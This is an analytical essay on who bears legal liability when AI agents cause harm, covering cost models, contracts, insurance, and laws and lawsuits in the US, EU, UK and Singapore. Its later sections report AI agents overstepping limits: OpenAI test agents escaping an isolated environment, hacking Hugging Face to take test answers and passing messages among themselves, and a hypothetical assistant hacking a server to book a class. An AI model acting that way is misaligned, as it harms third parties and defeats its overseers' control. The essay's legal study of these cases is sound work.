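The two rules can also work together. The firm could pay the victim in every case and recover the money from the developer if the developer left out a reasonable safeguard. A developer that omitted the safeguard would then owe $1.50 a task, so it would spend the $0.60 to include it. The firm would still pay for the accidents that happen anyway. Dropping the spending limit would save the firm $1 a task but raise its expected bill from $0.60 to $2, so it would keep the limit. A court would have to decide what safeguards were reasonable, but the developer and the firm would argue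 about that between themselves after the victim had been paid.

This arrangement also suits someone like the woman with the letter, who knows the firm's name from the letterhead but not who trained the model. Yao generally prefers to trace how each party contributed, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when the evidence needed to trace this is unavailable. A similar rule, joint and several liability, lets a victim collect the whole loss from any responsible party and leaves that party to recover the others' shares. The woman could then collect from the firm even if the developer is bankrupt or abroad, and the firm, which chose the developer, would bear that risk.

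Another approach is to give each party a percentage of the blame, as Colorado does for some discrimination claims, but the percentages may not be very precise. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue, who found that American juries were less likely to put more than half of the blame on a victim in states where the victim would then get nothing than in states where the award would only be reduced. One explanation is that jurors consider how a percentage will affect the award as well as who was at fault. Juries might also consider the consequences when they divide blame between a local employer and a large AI company.

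The employer's share of the loss should also depend on what the developer let it see. Some agents create sub-agents to do parts of a task. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the developer's design prevents the user from observing the sub-agents, the user's failure to step in should not relieve the developer of liability, because the design made that failure foreseeable. This seems right when the employer failed to monitor or correct the agent, but it would not excuse an employer that gave the agent a dangerous task or far more access than it needed.

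### Contracts that make the customer responsible

The employer and the developer can also divide the loss by contract, and if they bargain well, they may improve on the law's division. The developer's safeguard would save $0.90 a task for a firm that pays for every accident, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $0.90 for a safeguard that costs the developer $0.60. The law would then not need to make the developer liable at all.

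This depends on the firm knowing that the safeguard works. Shavell considers customers who know how risky a type of product is on average but can't tell which manufacturers' products are safer. A careful manufacturer can't charge them more, so without liability no manufacturer spends money on care. Many businesses that buy AI agents are probably in this position, including UK financial firms that rely on suppliers' assurances. A business can better judge whether an agent's safeguards work if it can test the agent thoroughly or buys from a developer with a published record of failures.

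Many customers also don't bargain. A small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which can make the customer responsible for supervision. In its terms of use for individuals effective December 2024, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. That is sensible for someone using a chatbot to draft a letter, but the same term in a contract for the collections agent would commit the firm to reviewing 5,000 decisions a day. The developer could then cite the missing review whenever something went wrong.

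Business software contracts also commonly cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees. If the firm pays $12,000 a year for an agent that causes a $50,000 loss, it could recover at most $12,000 from the developer, even if the developer was entirely at fault. Other terms may require the firm to reimburse the developer for outsiders' claims, instead of the developer reimbursing the firm.

These terms may be fair between two businesses. The developer charges less because it bears less risk, and the customer controls how it uses the agent. But Darapaneni and colleagues point out that such a contract does not allocate loss to or from the person harmed. The woman never agreed to the cap, so it should not limit what she can claim from either company. The cap can still affect her if the firm can't pay her without the developer's help.

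Caps also affect safety. If the law makes the firm liable and the contract limits what it can recover from the developer to a year's fees, the developer has little to lose from a serious defect. To make developers take more care, a legislature might have to restrict such caps, at least for defects the customer could not have discovered. Gabison and Xian argue that employers and providers should use contracts to divide the risk, but that courts and legislators first need to make clear who is liable without a contract.

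### Insurance, and firms that can't pay

Liability has little effect on a firm that can't pay. Suppose a company with only $10,000 uses the purchasing agent. An accident causes $50,000 of harm, but the company can lose at most $10,000, so its expected liability is no more than $1 a task. The spending limit costs $1 a task, so it can't save the company money. The company uses the agent without the limit until an accident bankrupts it, expecting to gain at least $2 a task.

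AI agents could make such companies more common. A business with 20 couriers usually owns vehicles and an office, whereas a business that runs 20 agents may own very little, particularly if a larger firm set it up to hold the losses.

The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Shavell explains that a person with $10,000 who insures against liability of $100,000 is paying for $90,000 of protection he doesn't need, since he could never have paid that part. A legislature can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but an asset minimum also excludes some small firms whose agents do more good than harm.

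Whether compulsory insurance makes agents safer depends on how well the insurer can check the purchasing firm's precautions. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $5 a task without the spending limit and $1.50 with it. If the insurer can confirm that the limit is on, the firm saves $3.50 in premiums by spending $1 on the limit. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the firm turns the limit off. Compulsory insurance would then compensate victims but make accidents more frequent than if the firm had to pay for them itself.

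An insurer can fairly easily confirm some precautions with agents by asking for the settings and a log of blocked purchases. It would find it harder to tell whether a human reviewer was paying attention. Insurance may therefore do more to encourage fixed limits than careful monitoring, and in the purchasing example fixed limits are the right choice.

Insurers also need to know how often agents cause harm. They can set prices for human drivers because they have decades of accident records. Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require standard incident reports and records of agents' actions, because nobody can price the risk without such data. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the wider effects of very capable systems. Car accidents mostly happen independently, but one fault in a widely used model could lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day.

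Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks or prepare to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. An employer whose insurer adopts such a clause may be covered for a clerk's careless letter but not for the same letter written by an AI agent. If the firm is also strictly liable, it has to pay from its own funds, buy separate cover or give the agent less to do. For some firms that would be a useful warning about the risk. But an insurer can also exclude AI because it lacks data, and the exclusion might then discourage firms from using agents that are quite safe.

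### Agents that are safer than staff

The strongest objection to strict liability is that it could keep people in jobs that software would do more safely. Clerks lose files and send letters to the wrong address, and drivers kill people. The objection did not arise in the purchasing example because the staff, by assumption, harmed nobody.

Suppose instead that staff cause $2 of harm per task, half of it through carelessness. Under vicarious liability, the employer pays for the careless half, or $1, and the victims bear the rest. An agent would cause only $1.50 of harm per task and save the firm $0.20 after the cost of precautions. Switching to the agent would leave society $0.70 better off, counting the $0.20 saving and the $0.50 reduction in harm. But if the firm has to pay for all the harm the agent causes, its compensation bill rises from $1 to $1.50. Switching would then cost the firm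 $0.30 per task, so it keeps its staff even though they cause more harm.

The objection is therefore right about this case. But a rule that charges the firm nothing for the agent's mistakes creates the opposite problem. A second agent, which also saves $0.20 a task but causes $3 of harm, illustrates this. The table gives the firm's gain or loss from replacing its staff with each agent. In the third row, half of each agent's harm comes from conduct that would be careless in a person.

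| What the firm pays for | Safer agent | More dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| All harm by the agent, but only careless harm by staff | −$0.30 | −$1.80 |
| No harm by the agent, but careless harm by staff | +$1.20 | +$1.20 |
| Only careless harm, by the agent or by staff | +$0.45 | −$0.30 |
| All harm, by the agent or by staff | +$0.70 | −$0.80 |
| Effect on society | +$0.70 | −$0.80 |

In this example, the firm makes the right choice under either rule that treats the agent and the staff alike. If the firm pays nothing for harm caused by agents, it prefers both agents to people, even the one that causes 50% more harm than people do. A firm whose agent counts as a tool is in roughly this position, as long as a court finds that the firm took reasonable care. The third row resembles Huberman's proposal to judge a machine's conduct as if it were a person's. Strict liability for all harm matches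 the effect on society exactly, but only if it also covers harm caused by staff, which would be a much larger change to the law.

The third rule would go wrong with different figures. The firm would switch to the agent too readily if carelessness caused nearly all the staff's harm but almost none of the agent's, and it would keep its staff too long if the reverse were true. The rule is also hard to apply when the agent does something no clerk would do. So strict liability may be more practical for agents that work very differently from people, even though it will sometimes delay the switch to a safer system.

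The delay it causes depends on how much safer and cheaper the agent is. With the same staff, a firm would still gain $2.50 under the harshest rule in the table from an agent that saved $3 a task and caused $1.50 of harm. Strict liability mainly deters firms from using agents whose advantage is small. A legislature that wanted firms to use those agents, perhaps because they will improve with experience, could subsidise them. Exempting firms from liability would also encourage their use, but the people the agents injure would bear the cost.

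## What have courts and legislatures decided so far?

Courts have decided very little about fully autonomous AI agents. Most rulings that lawyers cite concern chatbots, hiring software or access to websites. Legislatures have done more, but their approaches differ. From December 2027, the European Union will require businesses to supervise some AI systems. California has abolished one excuse for an AI system's behaviour, though a careful business can still defend itself. New EU rules on defective products, which start on 9 December 2026, can make a developer liable even if the employer supervised the system badly.

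None of these laws makes an employer vicariously liable for an AI agent, as it would be for a clerk.

### In force: the Air Canada chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about its reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* reports that the chatbot told him he could book at full price and claim the discount within 90 days. That was wrong, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

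Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but the passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) shows that it was the tribunal's. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

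In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal did not ask what checks the airline could have made, or whether any would have caught the wrong answer, so it came close to treating the error itself as proof of carelessness.

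The decision is encouraging for people whom AI systems harm, but it has limits as a precedent. It does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. Moffatt was also a customer who had asked the airline a question, whereas the woman in the invoice case had never dealt with the firm. And the chatbot only answered him, rather than choosing a series of actions that affected a stranger.

### In force: California's AB 316

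Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In California, neither the invoice firm nor the developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had decided by itself to threaten the woman.

The same statute lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The firm could try to show that the woman hired her solicitor because of a different company's letter. It could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected this kind of harm, though that would be difficult for a firm that lets software trace debtors. Or it could blame the developer for a search tool that hid how weak the match was.

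Two trade groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill, and TechNet warned that it risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection disagreed, writing that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". According to the committee's analysis, the bill removes a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed anyway.

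The committee also quoted a more ambitious reading from the Assembly's Judiciary Committee, under which the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had acted unforeseeably. But both committees were examining versions from the spring of 2025, and the enacted statute expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. A firm may not argue that the agent chose the act by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to choose such an act. Courts will have to separate these two similar-sounding arguments.

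AB 316 does not require supervision. A lack of supervision can still be evidence of negligence, as it could before the law. In the case of the ignored note, the woman would probably still lose in California, because she would have to prove that the firm was careless.

Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, expects courts to look at how a business chose its supplier, tested the agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents. It adds that running fairly autonomous systems with little oversight may seem reasonable today but negligent later, once better practices are common. A court that follows *Roe*, the case of the cracked ampoules, would judge a 2026 letter by what firms knew in 2026.

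### In force but mostly postponed: the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires supervision only of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used for recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

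Article 26 applies to the employer, and its duties cover all three parts of supervision:

- Instructing: the employer must use the system according to the developer's instructions.
- Watching: it must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Correcting: if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities.

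Neither article generally requires a person to approve each action, so an employer could lawfully run a fully autonomous high-risk agent if someone competent can monitor and stop it. It is less clear how much monitoring is enough. A credit controller overseeing 5,000 decisions a day might have the training, the authority and a stop button, but she would rarely know when to press it. Given the experiments on human reviewers, a regulator who took the word "effectively" seriously would have to consider her workload as well as her qualifications.

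These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not debt collection. A firm whose AI agent only chases unpaid invoices therefore probably has no duty under articles 14 and 26 to have anyone oversee it. If the agent also scores debtors to decide who can pay in instalments, the firm probably does have that duty.

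The Act also gives an injured person no right to compensation. Regulators can fine an employer that breaks article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small businesses. Whether the breach helps the victim's claim depends on national law. A court might well treat the lack of an overseer as strong evidence of negligence, but the victim would still have to show that an overseer would have prevented the harm.

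### Adopted and withdrawn: the EU's two liability directives

The European Commission proposed two laws on compensation in September 2022. The EU adopted only the one aimed mainly at manufacturers.

The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

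A victim who cannot see inside an AI system gets some help proving her claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she may only have to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

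The employer's supervision hardly affects this claim. Suppose an AI-controlled forklift breaks a visitor's foot in a warehouse, after the developer left out an obvious safeguard and the warehouse firm ignored two near misses. The firm's failure doesn't reduce what the developer owes the visitor, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's contribution. The developer can then try to recover part of the money from the firm. The firm isn't liable under the directive just for using the forklift, but it can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the machine outside the developer's control.

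The woman with the letter would probably get nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover a solicitor's bill alone. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped more with claims against employers. A victim suing an employer over a high-risk system would have had to prove fault by showing that the employer had failed to use or monitor the system as instructed, or to suspend it when necessary. If this failure was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, the court would generally have presumed that it had, unless the employer proved otherwise.

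It can be hard to prove that a lack of supervision caused a victim's harm. If a firm should have had somebody read a random 2% of its AI agent's letters but didn't, a victim may be unable to show that the reader would have seen the letter that harmed her. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume causation in some cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims therefore remain a matter for national law. Section 831 of Germany's Civil Code goes further than the proposal in one way, since it also presumes the employer's fault, but lawmakers wrote it for human workers.

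### Pending: hiring software and shopping agents

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is suing the company that supplied the hiring software instead of the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, alleges discrimination. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without success. The court has had to consider who is responsible when an employer leaves a decision to another company's software.

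Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, alleged that Workday's customers had handed part of a traditional hiring task to its software, which rejected some applicants and recommended others. Lin distinguished this from software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set. Under her reasoning, a vendor is more exposed to liability when its software makes more of the hiring decision.

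The "agent" in this theory is Workday, a company that can be sued and can pay, not its software. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

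In her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, she let most of the amended lawsuit continue, including claims under California law and the federal disability statute, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that California law should not cover jobs and applicants elsewhere. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that it was enough at this stage for the plaintiffs to have alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

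Human oversight is central to Workday's defence. A spokesperson told ITPro that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". In filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It said the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Workday has asked the court to deny applicants permission to sue as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

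The claim against Workday would be weaker if recruiters read the applications and decided for themselves, and much stronger if they mostly accepted the software's ranking, even though a person formally made the final decision. The employers could be liable in either case, because a disparate impact claim does not depend on whether they supervised the software carefully.

Employers in California have another reason to follow the case. Diez notes in *From Hire to Fire* that the state's Civil Rights Council broadened its own definition of "agent" in 2025 regulations, which also give weight to an employer's efforts to test for bias. Those regulations are already in force, so an employer that tested its hiring software can cite those tests in court.

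Even if a user closely supervises an AI agent, its access to a website may be unlawful if the website's owner has not allowed it. Frankfurt Kurnit describes *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which an AI agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts and shopped for them at their request. In March 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity, the company behind the agent, to stop for now. The judge found that the agent probably broke federal and state computer crime laws because the customers had given permission but Amazon had not. The case had reached an appeals court by June.

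### Pending: the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face

The two lawsuits about OpenAI's agents concern a failure of supervision more directly. In July 2026 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The test prompted them to find advanced ways to exploit software weaknesses. The models got out of the environment and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

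OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It also accepted that the incident pointed to a need for better protection during tests and closer monitoring of internal ones. A plaintiff could use these statements to argue that the earlier monitoring was inadequate, although they are not an admission of legal fault.

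Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI was watching. The company wrote that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after the attack was contained. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already caught its agents passing messages to one another in early July and did not fully succeed in stopping them. If that is right, OpenAI resembles an employer that warned a misbehaving worker and did not check whether the warning had helped.

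Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. Hugging Face itself has not sued. LASST says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes such access. LASST also cites AB 316 to block the defense that the agents did the hacking (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

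AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI knew it had told its models to hack something, but it may not have known they would hack Hugging Face. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) identifies this as the general difficulty with computer crime laws, because most require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove if a company didn't know what its agent was doing. On that view, a company that watches its agents closely could be easier to convict than one that doesn't, at least if it sees the attack and lets it continue.

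LASST also makes supervision part of its case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of switching off safeguards and then failing to supervise the agents carefully, which LASST calls an unfair business practice. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

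Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the breach. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists claims of deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance. The case is mostly about issues other than the breach, and much of it concerns children who use ChatGPT.

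The agents became part of the case on 28 September, when Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports that his motion cites AI systems that escaped their constraints and entered other organisations' computers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. He wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the motion's allegation that the defendants "provide a service without fully knowing how it works".

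Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of choosing to release a product it did not understand. An employer might use the same lack of understanding as an excuse, since it could hardly supervise what it did not understand. German law allows an argument similar to Uthmeier's against an employer that gives dangerous work to someone it cannot supervise.

OpenAI is in a worse position than most employers would be. It trained the models, chose the test, removed the safeguards and ran the agents, so it has no supplier to blame. An employer that bought its agent could argue more convincingly that the harm was unforeseeable or the developer's fault. Even a victory for LASST or Florida might therefore have little bearing on a firm that uses someone else's product for ordinary work.

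### Proposed: the AI Agent Accountability Act

The breach also led to a bill in the US Senate. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill is about hacking and sets different standards for people who run agents and people who build them.

An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking, according to MeriTalk. A developer would be criminally as well as civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask courts to block offending operators and developers.

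The operator's standard is hard to interpret because it is unclear what it means for an AI agent to be reckless. In people, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Hawley described the standard more clearly in an opinion article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that version, a court would examine the employer's state of mind and would not have to examine the agent's.

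Suppose a firm's agent finds a supplier's password and uses it to get into the supplier's system. If the agent had done the same thing last week and the firm had left it running unchanged, a court could easily find the firm reckless. If the firm had just never read the logs, it might have been only careless, and the bill might not apply. So failing to supervise would count as fault for an operator in serious cases, while the developer's standard is closer to ordinary negligence. The bill would not cover the letter to the wrong woman, because it involved no hacking.

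Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright reviewed the law on 9 November. The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI and many Republicans prefer voluntary commitments. Krishnan reports that the Senate hearing on the breach ended without agreement on what to do next.

Criminal liability is also the most contested part. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. The panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. A scheme that paid victims regardless of fault would make supervision irrelevant to their compensation, though the insurer might still consider it when setting the premium.

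Diez explains that another American proposal, the No Robot Bosses Act of 2024, would bar employers from relying exclusively on AI for employment decisions and require them to provide testing, training and human oversight. The bill would protect workers and applicants, but would not cover what an employer's agent does to outsiders.

### Non-binding statements in the UK and Singapore

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, has prepared a statement on harm caused by AI. Its statements do not bind courts, but judges have relied on earlier ones. According to Mandagere's summary, the statement rules out vicarious liability for the AI system itself, so an injured person usually has to show that a person or organisation was careless. English law doesn't impose a general duty to supervise AI, but a failure to supervise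 it may count as carelessness.

In Singapore, a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by IMDA, the government agency behind the framework on agentic AI, published a discussion paper in May 2026. A column in The Business Times by an executive at GovTech, the government's technology agency, gives an example of the problem. A woman tells her AI assistant to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it and leaks other people's information. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

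Negligence law would be hard to apply at each step. The model's developer may never have heard of the company whose server the agent attacked, so it is unclear whether the developer owed that company a duty of care. Even the general kind of harm was hard to foresee, since a cyberattack is very different from booking a class. The cause could be the woman's instruction, a gap in the assistant's safety rules or something in the model's training, and an outsider has little chance of working out which.

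Singapore's courts have dealt with automated decisions before, in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the court had to decide whether a mistake made them void. Since programs have no beliefs, the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the software. It found no reason to undo the trades and held Quoine liable for cancelling them. That approach suited a program that always did what its code prescribed, but it works less well for the class-booking agent, because no programmer had considered breaking into a server to book a class.

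The column cautions against the obvious alternative, strict liability, which would make certain companies pay for accidents regardless of how careful they were. It argues that companies would have no reason to test their agents thoroughly, because they would face the same liability as a company that released something half-finished. That would be true of a flat charge on every company, but under strict liability a company with fewer accidents pays less.
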